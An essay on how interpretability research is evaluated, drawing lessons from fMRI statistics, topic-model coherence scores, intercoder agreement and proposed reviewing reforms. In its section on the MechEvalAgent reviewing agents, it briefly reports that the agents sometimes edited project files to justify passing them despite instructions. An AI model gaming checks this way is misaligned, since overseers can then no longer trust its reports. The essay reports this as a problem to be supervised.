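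In another respect, networks are harder to study than people, because nobody has shown that SAE features are stable traits of a model. An infection is present or absent before anyone tests for it, and psychologists can check whether a person's scores last from one year to the next. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* cites evidence that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when their random starting points differ. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that the concepts an SAE finds depend on its training data, and that steering can work on some inputs and fail on others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that even a feature that keeps reappearing may have the wrong label.

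A label can also be partly right, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds to pets. Hui and Walter's method requires the true answer in each case to be yes or no, so researchers would first have to decide how accurate a label must be to count as correct. Otherwise, they would get precise error rates without having defined what counts as an error.

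## How do neuroscience, text analysis and qualitative research judge interpretations?

A label for an artificial neuron is an interpretation, so it can be partly right, whereas a diagnosis of an infection is usually either right or wrong. Neuroscientists, text analysts and qualitative researchers also publish interpretations that have no correct answer to compare them with. Some of their checks would suit interpretability papers, and reviewers could learn from how others have failed.

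### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. A typical scan covers about 130,000 small blocks called voxels, and researchers test each one to see whether its signal changes during a task. If they count a voxel as active when p < 0.001, about 130 voxels will pass by chance even if the task affects none of them.

*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a 2009 conference poster by the psychologists Bennett, Baird and colleagues, describes a scan of a dead salmon. The researchers showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, and found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

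They then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for multiple comparisons. One limits the chance of getting any false positives in the scan, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported as active. Neither analysis found any active voxels, even when the researchers relaxed the limit from 5 to 25 per cent.

Neuroscientists already knew about these corrections. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study*, published in 2008, told authors to always describe the problem and account for it, and every major analysis package included a correction. Bennett and colleagues suspected that some researchers avoided correcting because it makes real effects harder to detect. They counted how many papers from 2008 had used a correction. Yeung's *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (2018) later compared several similar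 surveys.

| Published | Papers surveyed | No correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 490 from five journals | 29% |
| 2007–2012 | 241 | 41% |
| 2010–2011 | 100 from six leading journals | 19% |
| 2010–2011 | 814 from seven leading journals | 6% |
| 2017 | 388 from 125 journals | 4% |

Practice clearly improved, but it's hard to say how much the salmon study contributed. The surveys covered different journals, and two of them gave very different results for the same two years. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, a blog post about the humorous award the team won in 2012, suggests only that the study may have been part of the reason for the improvement. Two journals also issued guidelines on statistical thresholds in 2016.

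Many researchers who now correct their results still do so leniently. Most look for clusters of neighbouring voxels, which requires choosing a p-value threshold for including a voxel in a cluster. Methodologists recommend 0.001 or stricter, because looser thresholds can produce far too many false positives even after correction. Yeung found that 142 of 270 such studies used a looser threshold or did not report one. Only 23 per cent of the studies using the program FSL met the recommendation, compared with 71 per cent of those using SPM. FSL's default was 0.01, so many researchers probably left it unchanged.

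*A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* found 152 papers that used the article to justify their threshold, but only 30 used the thresholds it recommended.

The equivalent rule for interpretability would be to report how many components the researcher searched and correct for that number. Someone who tests 10,000 neurons for a response to dogs at p < 0.001 can expect about ten to pass by chance. Bennett and colleagues also mention that researchers can search more freely if they choose a region using half the data and test it on the other half. The dog-detector paper could easily do this by choosing the neuron with one set of photographs and reporting its responses to another.

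"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" (2025) brought this concern about chance results to interpretability, but machine learning conferences mostly leave it to individual reviewers. ICML tells reviewers to check that experiments test the hypotheses, so a reviewer there could ask for a correction for multiple comparisons. The correction would remove only chance matches, so a neuron that responds to fur could still be wrongly labeled "dog".

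### A microprocessor as a test animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its "behaviours". They knew how all 3,510 transistors were connected and could record every one. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, since they can read all of a network's weights and activations.

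Engineers explain the chip as a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two stored numbers, for instance) and stores the result. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard methods would lead a neuroscientist towards this explanation.

| Method | What it found | What it got wrong or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", some with recognisable jobs | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
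| Removing one transistor at a time | Some transistors that only one game needed | Those transistors do general jobs, such as helping to add numbers |
| Comparing activity with the screen | Transistors that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel | The ones examined had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences between regions | It missed one real influence and reported another that did not exist |
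| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip uses these signals to process instructions |

The removal experiment is the closest to ablation in interpretability. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Removing some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. A researcher could correctly report that Donkey Kong will not start without a certain transistor, but wrongly conclude that the transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong.

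Jonas and Kording accept that a processor is not a brain, but they point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it is small and deterministic and its parts are all alike. Their experiment was still a hard test in one way, because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation, but interpretability researchers often can, by choosing inputs that differ in only one respect. The study is therefore a better argument against naming a component after the one task a researcher happened to test than against ablation itself.

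The dog-detector paper would therefore need to report how ablation affects other categories. A paper that introduces a new method would first need to test it on a system with a known mechanism, as Jonas and Kording recommend for neuroscience. Interpretability researchers can already use compiled networks and InterpBench for this. The large conferences don't require such a test, but authors can include one and reviewers can request one.

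### Do people recognise the topics?

Text analysts use topic models to find themes in collections too large to read. A topic model represents each theme as a list of words with probabilities, and each document as a mixture of themes. One theme from *New York Times* articles had "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" among its most probable words. There is no correct list of themes for a newspaper, so researchers used to compare models mainly by how well they predicted the words in documents held back from training. They then printed a few sensible-looking themes to show that the model was also meaningful.

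*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people could make sense of the themes. In its word-intrusion task, a person sees a theme's five most probable words shuffled with one word from elsewhere, and picks the one that doesn't belong. Most people can find the intruder among "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", but if the theme is incoherent, they have to guess. In one theme, the model grouped "taxis" with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", and seven out of eight people chose "taxis" instead of the actual intruder.

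A second task tested how the models had assigned themes to documents. People read the title and opening of an article, then picked the one theme out of four that did not fit. The other three were those the model had ranked as most relevant to the article.

The researchers compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 themes. The correlated topic model generally predicted held-out text best, but people found its themes the hardest to understand. Adding themes also tended to improve prediction while making intruders harder to spot. The correlated model may have been at a slight disadvantage in the intruder test, because its themes overlap and the intruder could come from a closely related theme. But it also did worse when people judged which themes fitted an article.

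A similar test would be easy to design for the dog neuron. People would see five of its top photographs and one from another neuron's top set, and try to pick out the intruder. This would show whether the five photographs have something in common, but not what it is. A neuron that responds to fur would pass, and so would many random directions, judging by the patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. Machine learning conferences evidently don't require even a test like this, since few of the interpretability papers they accept include a user study.

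### When a score replaced the people

Running a human study for every new topic model is slow, so researchers looked for a score that would predict people's judgments. They settled on normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which is high when a theme's words often appear near one another in a large collection of text. For two words a and b,

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b),

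where P(a) is the share of short stretches of text that contain a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both. If each word appears in 1 per cent of stretches and they appear together in 0.5 per cent, the score is 0.74. If they appear together only as often as chance predicts, it is 0.

A 2014 study found that NPMI agreed reasonably well with people's judgments of the topic models of the time. Researchers kept using the score when they began building topic models from neural networks. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers on these neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent themes than earlier models, but none had checked this systematically with people. Many also left out details needed to reproduce the score, such as the collection of text used to calculate it.

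Hoyle and colleagues then compared two neural models with an older one, with at least 15 people judging each theme. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI. People found intruders more easily in that model's themes, but gave higher ratings to the older model's. The automated scores correlated with human judgments at only about 0.2 to 0.5. Even the best of these scores differed significantly between models about a fifth of the time when people saw no meaningful difference.

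The score rated obscure themes too highly. A list of stock-market abbreviations such as "otc", "6mo" and "nyse" scored 0.56, but people rated its coherence 1.6 out of 3 on average. A list with "medicaid", "medicare", "hospitals", "welfare", "uninsured" and "patients" scored 0.13, but people rated it 2.8. Some of the disagreement arose because people didn't know the words, and judgments of the winning neural model improved when the researchers excluded anyone unfamiliar with them. But the score still exaggerated the differences between models.

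Hoyle and colleagues do not treat the human tasks as ground truth either. People often failed to find the intruder in topics drawn from property listings and obituaries, although a newspaper's archivist might have recognised both topics immediately. Hoyle and colleagues recommend starting from what users of topic models need.

Interpretability researchers face the same risk when they use a language model to score descriptions of SAE features. Even if the scores match people's judgments for one type of SAE, a new type may produce features whose descriptions score highly for other reasons. Researchers who compare types would need to check the scores against people's judgments for each type. ICLR's rules on additional experiments would let reviewers request this check.

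### Groupings for a purpose

Topic models are related to clustering, which sorts items into groups without being given the right groups. In *Clustering*, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue that nobody can judge a clustering method without knowing why someone wants the groups. A vet might sort photographs of dogs by breed, while a photographer might sort them by lighting, and neither grouping is more correct. They want researchers to evaluate methods differently for different uses, and to build a taxonomy of clustering problems instead of looking for one method that is best at everything.

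This argument applies well to the size of an SAE's dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs where a larger one has a feature for each breed. An engineer fixing a classifier that confuses huskies with wolves would want the larger one, but the smaller one might be enough to filter out pictures of animals. A paper would have to name a use and test the dictionary on it. The 2025 Actionable Interpretability workshop and NeurIPS's Use-Inspired type favour such work, but authors can submit interpretability papers elsewhere or under another type.

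The argument is less convincing for claims about mechanisms. For example, ablating the dog neuron either lowers the dog score or doesn't, no matter what anyone wants to do with the answer.

### Agreement between coders

Social researchers often analyze interviews by attaching labels, called codes, to passages in the transcripts and building an account from the codes. If only one person does the coding, the result may reflect that person's expectations, so many researchers have a second person code some of the same passages independently.

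The percentage of passages on which the coders agree can mislead. Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a lesson for people who study software, points out that two coders who label everything "bug fix" will agree 100 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 100 passages and mark the ones that express distrust of doctors. They then do the same for another 100 passages, where the theme is more common. These numbers are invented:

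| | Rare theme | Common theme |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each coder says yes to 10 per cent of the passages. By chance, both would say yes to 1 per cent and no to 81 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent even with no shared understanding of distrust. They actually agree on 90 per cent, which is 8 points above chance, out of a possible 18.

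There is no agreed threshold for acceptable interrater reliability. MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* gives a scale on which 0.44 is moderate and 0.80 is substantial, while UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) calls those values fair and moderate.

Interpretability researchers could take a random sample of features, have two people independently judge whether each feature's label fits, and report kappa. A low kappa would be a serious problem, because if two people looking at the same photographs can't agree on whether "dog" fits, the label is too vague to test. A high kappa would be less informative, because both people would have seen the same nine photographs. Machine learning conferences leave this check to reviewers too.

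### Is agreement the right aim?

Qualitative researchers dispute the value of agreement between coders. According to *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020), some consider measuring it inappropriate or unnecessary for their goals, although doing so can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. *The use of intercoder reliability in qualitative interview data analysis* asks whether two researchers should find the same themes in a transcript or produce different accounts of it. Someone who has spent months with the people in a study may notice things that a second coder would miss, and a team that keeps only the codes everyone can apply may lose the less obvious ones.

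That defence is weaker for a neural network. Two readers can draw different and equally valuable lessons from an interview, but if one researcher says that a neuron responds to dogs and another says it responds to fur, an experiment can show that at least one is wrong. Different accounts are more useful earlier, when researchers are still deciding which hypotheses to test.

In the 1980s the education researchers Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed four criteria for judging qualitative research without a numerical coefficient. Credibility is how much confidence readers can have in the findings. Transferability is how far the findings might apply elsewhere. Dependability is whether the findings are stable over time, and confirmability is whether they come from the data rather than the researcher's preferences.

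Recent health studies illustrate what meeting these criteria involves. *Risk factors for manifestations of frailty in hospitalized older adults* checked credibility by presenting its findings to a five-member public and patient group, who said that some of the findings matched their own experience. *Empathy in Workplace Relationships*, a 2026 study of young nurses, looked for accounts that contradicted its interpretation, and described the setting and participants in enough detail for readers to judge whether the findings would apply elsewhere. *Causes and effects of theory-practice gap during clinical practice* kept an audit trail, a record of the steps and decisions in the research, and a 91-page notebook of the researchers' reflections on their choices.

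A network cannot confirm an interpretation the way a patient can. Researchers can ask a language model about a label for one of its own neurons, but its answer may be plausible without being faithful. They can more easily copy the search for contradictory cases, which for the dog neuron would mean looking for cats and carpets that activate it strongly.

Transferability would require authors to describe the model, layer and data precisely enough for readers to judge where else the finding might hold. TMLR's rules allow a modest claim of this kind, but it would probably not meet the Alignment Journal's standards.

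An audit trail would probably be the most useful of these practices for interpretability, and one of the easiest to adopt, since researchers can record their experiments automatically. It would list the neurons the researcher inspected before choosing this one, the labels they considered and the experiments that failed. A reviewer would judge the nine photographs very differently if they knew that the researcher had rejected 400 other neurons. Distill came closest to asking for this when it scored articles on how easily readers could replicate or falsify the results, but readers can replicate a result without learning how many neurons the researcher rejected.

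Researchers in human–computer interaction (HCI) have already had to reconcile these traditions, because their conferences publish both experiments and interview studies. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) says that how, and even whether, to establish reliability in qualitative research is "an oft-debated ...", and offers guidelines for HCI researchers.

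*Performing Rigor* (2026) draws on an analysis of 919 publications that cite those guidelines. It reports that qualitative HCI papers are routinely expected to include reflexivity, an account of how the researchers' own position affected their interpretation. It warns that this account can become a formality that describes the researchers but barely explains how they reached their interpretation. An audit trail could also become a formality if authors attached thousands of lines of experiment logs that no reviewer had time to read.

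## Would changes to reviewing help?

Authors can treat any new requirement as a formality, so a change to reviewing needs evidence that it improves research. Researchers have proposed checklists, continued review after publication, AI agents that rerun experiments, and separate tracks for papers that test earlier work. There is some evidence about each, but none of it comes from comparing interpretability papers reviewed with and without the change.

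### Checklists and criteria

In response to the lack of clear definitions in the papers they surveyed, Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist with five requirements.

| Requirement | What meets it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | A precise objective for a stated use and audience | "Human-understandable concepts", with no definition of a concept |
| Falsifiable claims | An experiment could refute the main claim | A claim that authors treat as self-evident |
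| Faithfulness | A test that matches the stated objective | A picture offered as validation |
| Application | A concrete real-world use | "Helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | A test with the intended users in the intended setting | Synthetic metrics alone |

Their example of a clear definition is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest feasible change to an input that would change the output, such as a slightly higher income for a rejected loan applicant. They concede that perhaps no paper meets all five requirements, but earlier papers have met each one separately. They also want reviewers to count a well-formulated problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right.

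The criticism mainly concerns methods that are supposed to help someone, not research that only tries to understand networks. Someone defending the dog-detector paper could therefore say that the checklist doesn't apply to it.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes criteria that would apply to both kinds of research. A claim is falsifiable if a test could show it to be wrong. It is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism, even on somewhat different inputs. It is predictive if it implies what the model will do in new situations.

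The paper's example is a translation model whose training text contains no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words might detect either doctors or men. Researchers could repeatedly reproduce the evidence for either interpretation without learning which is right. To find out, they would need a case where the two interpretations predict different results, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

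The paper rates four families of methods, and none meets all three criteria.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their output on concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings apply to whole families, so they are a poor guide to any one submission. A paper that uses a probe can make a claim that is easy to refute or one that no experiment could test.

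### Do authors take checklists seriously?

NLP conferences already use a checklist of 23 questions about limitations, data, experiments, human participants and AI assistance. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 of the completed checklists that EMNLP published for the papers it accepted in 2025. In the main track, 44.9 per cent of authors' explanations for answering "no" were empty or too brief. Six per cent of the checklists contained contradictory answers, such as saying that a study had no human participants but that the paper reported how they were paid.

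Jinnath and Zhao also describe a 2023 study by Magnusson and others of 10,405 papers submitted with an earlier reproducibility checklist. Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, although some authors had given the same answer to every question. Reviewers may have rewarded the "yes" answers themselves, or careful authors may have written better papers and also been able to answer "yes" more often. Neither study shows whether filling in the checklist improved anyone's research.

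Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations. That would prevent empty answers, but a language model can produce enough words in seconds. Answers to interpretability questions would also be harder to check than most answers on the NLP form. A reviewer can quickly see whether a paper reports its computing budget, but nearly every author will say their main claim is falsifiable.

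### Reviewing that continues after publication

Conferences stop reviewing a paper once they accept it, and Lan and colleagues complain that later findings about a paper are scattered across forums, chat servers and social media. For example, someone retested the GPT-2 circuit of Wang et al. with causal scrubbing, recovered only a fraction of the original effect, and reported this in a LessWrong comment, where few readers of the paper would look.

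Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers could post critiques, replications, negative results and unfinished experiments at any time. Users could trace the assumptions behind a claim and be warned if one turned out to be false. They could also turn recurring criticisms into guidelines, which anyone could challenge with new evidence.

A hypothetical audit illustrates how such a guideline might help. A paper uses activation patching to find the components that a medical model uses to flag possible heart attacks. The auditors can reproduce the main results, and the altered prompts are sensible, but the paper measures only the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors measure the gap between the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the components the paper identified have no effect or a negative one. An experienced researcher might have spotted this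 problem without the guideline, but a reviewer from another field would probably have needed it.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no users yet, so there are no results to judge. Distill, which also relied on volunteers, is not an encouraging precedent.

### What standards achieved in biology and medicine

Lan and colleagues cite two scientific precedents as evidence that standards work, but do not say what either achieved. MIAME, published in 2001, lists the minimum information that biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence.

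MIAME's record is mixed. Leading journals adopted it and told authors to make their data public. In 2009 John Ioannidis and others reported trying to repeat one analysis from each of 18 microarray papers that *Nature Genetics* had published in 2005 and 2006. They reproduced two, partly reproduced six and could not reproduce ten, mostly because the data were unavailable. The journal had evidently not made sure that authors followed the standard.

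GRADE gives people who write medical guidelines a common way to express doubt about the evidence. It has spread widely, and its users include the World Health Organization and the Cochrane network of medical reviewers, but this does not show that the underlying studies got better.

### Rerunning the experiments

Reviewers rarely have time to check whether a paper's code and data are complete, but AI agents might be able to. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a set of agents that examine an interpretability project's code and data as well as its written report. Some agents check whether the conclusions follow from the results. Another reruns the experiments without seeing the report, and a separate agent compares the new results with the old ones. Others test whether the finding holds for a new model or new data.

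The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, ten attempts to replicate published research and ten investigations of open questions, and people had written the other ten. Three of the researchers divided the projects among themselves, assessed them with the same checklists MechEvalAgent used, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, and its judgments matched theirs more than 80 per cent of the time. Versions that could not run code matched only about 45 per cent of the time.

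Rerunning the code exposed faults that a reader could not have seen. One report gave a score of 0.66 for a circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. A human-written repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in the paper. Readers could have found other faults by comparing the numbers with the text. One AI-written report said its results strongly supported the known GPT-2 circuit, though the circuit had kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance.

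People still caught errors the agents missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, a human judge noticed that a number presented as an average over all tasks came from the translation task alone.

The 51 extra problems are probably not all serious. Much of the disagreement about reproducibility arose because the agents marked repeated blocks of code as a fault and the people did not. The judges rated the agents' assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were judging their own system. More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this is weak evidence about conference papers because AI agents had produced two-thirds of the projects.

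The agents need supervision too. In early runs, they sometimes edited a project's files to justify passing it, despite instructions not to. Stricter prompts and restrictions on file access mostly stopped this.

Even a perfect rerun of the code would not settle the dog-detector claim, because it would find the same nine photographs again. Tests on new data might show that the neuron responds to fur, but the human judges thought some of these tests were shallow. Sometimes the agents only checked whether the early layers of another model did a similar job.

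### A place for refutations

Machine learning conferences have no regular way to correct a faulty paper after accepting it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that conferences should review critiques formally, link them to the papers they criticise, and let the original authors respond. Reviewers would ask whether a critique was correct, constructive and about an important claim.

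One of their examples is close to interpretability. A *Nature* paper and two highlighted NeurIPS papers reported that activity patterns like those in mammals' brains emerge naturally when networks learn to track their position. Schaeffer and others later found that the patterns came from the researchers' design choices.

Schaeffer and colleagues chose "refutations" over "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible while the story around it is misleading. The nine photographs are a good example. They also note that nobody can refute a claim whose terms are undefined. They quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who complained that a paper had called its method private without saying what that meant, so no attack could count as breaking it. Likewise, nobody can refute a paper's claim to have found a "dog detector" if the paper never defines the term.

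Critiques can already appear in the main tracks. NeurIPS published the randomisation checks by Adebayo and colleagues, and ICML accepted the rival account of group multiplication. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers have a harder time in review, because reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticised and occasionally have ties to it.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers makes a similar complaint about reviews of his group's papers, which describe the limits of neural networks as models of human vision and thought. He says that reviewers seldom dispute the findings but reject the papers for not solving the problem they identify. When ICML rejected one of the papers, the editor wrote that it "does not propose a method to overcome" the failures it described. The editor added that this was not necessary for acceptance, but asked for a more thorough investigation. Bowers thinks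 it should be enough to refute the conclusions people drew from existing models, without ruling out every model someone might build later.

All of Bowers's examples come from the group's own papers, which may have had other weaknesses. The examples still show that some reviewers treated a missing solution as a serious fault, even though a critique of an interpretability method can be valuable precisely because nobody has a replacement yet. NeurIPS's contribution type for negative results now addresses part of the complaint.

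Two reproducibility tracks opened in 2026. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes its track as an experiment and welcomes both successful and failed reproductions. A paper must first be accepted by the journal TMLR, and NeurIPS then gives it a place at the conference but not in the proceedings. The work it re-examines must have appeared in a leading conference or journal since 2025. This rule excludes much of the most influential interpretability research, including the 2023 paper on the GPT-2 circuit and everything Anthropic has published only on its own website.

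BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* comes closer to what interpretability needs. It invited papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results and add random baselines, effect sizes, or tests on other models and datasets. It said such work often lacks a venue because its scope is narrow. It encouraged negative results, but said the aim was to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity. This is a gentler aim than Bowers or Schaeffer and colleagues have in mind. The organisers do not appear to have published overall results yet.

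### False confidence and premature rules

A paper that passes a checklist may look more reliable than it is. Lan and colleagues reply that passing should count as one consideration among many. Bai and colleagues say that passing their checks does not guarantee quality, while failing shows that something needs fixing. This advice is sensible, but a tired reviewer with several papers left may not follow it.

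Refutations can create false confidence too. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a case in which researchers reported that a defence against attacks on image classifiers was ineffective, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. This is a good reason to let researchers whose work is challenged take part in reviewing the refutation.

Others worry that fixed standards would shut out exploratory work. Lan and colleagues want only minimal guidelines that can be revised, and argue that starting early would expose disagreements. They answer the objection that methods change too quickly by arguing that activation patching, steering and the search for circuits are likely to last.

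The history of SAEs gives some support to the sceptics. A guideline written in 2024 might well have required automated scores for feature descriptions, which Heap and colleagues soon questioned. Venues with revisable guidelines could have dropped the requirement, but authors would already have spent time meeting it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt that standards will emerge by themselves, as they did in deep learning, if researchers keep inventing methods. They argue that anyone could see whether deep learning's predictions were improving, but explanation research has no such clear measure of progress, so more methods may only add to the confusion.

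The proposed standards can also seem to conflict. Moshkovitz and colleagues want explanations tested with users, while Lan and colleagues list reliance on subjective human scoring as a warning sign. The two are compatible if participants perform a task instead of giving opinions, but one reviewer of a paper could easily ask for a user study that another would dismiss.

### Who would do the extra work?

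Submissions have grown faster than the supply of reviewers. According to Bai and colleagues, NeurIPS received 1,420 papers in 2013 and 21,575 in 2025. ACL received more than 12,000 for its 2026 conference (ACL, 2026). Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that conferences can fix this by reforming ordinary review, since reviewers are unpaid and have only weeks to look for flaws that may take much longer to find. A critic of a published paper can take as long as necessary, but somebody must review the critique, and NeurIPS has left most of that work to TMLR's volunteers.

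Lan and colleagues hope to attract volunteers by giving them public credit. Reviewers could build a portfolio, as programmers do with their code, and people who contributed a replication or a small correction would be credited by name. This might appeal to newcomers who need to show what they can do, but it offers less to established researchers, whose careers still depend mainly on new papers.

Automation could save more time. Human judges in the MechEvalAgent study spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, while the agents usually took under 30 minutes, or about an hour for human-written repositories. Bai and colleagues suggest having agents rerun code and people judge novelty and framing. The 20 problems that only people found involved interpretation and scope, and a reviewer of the dog-detector paper would have to judge both.
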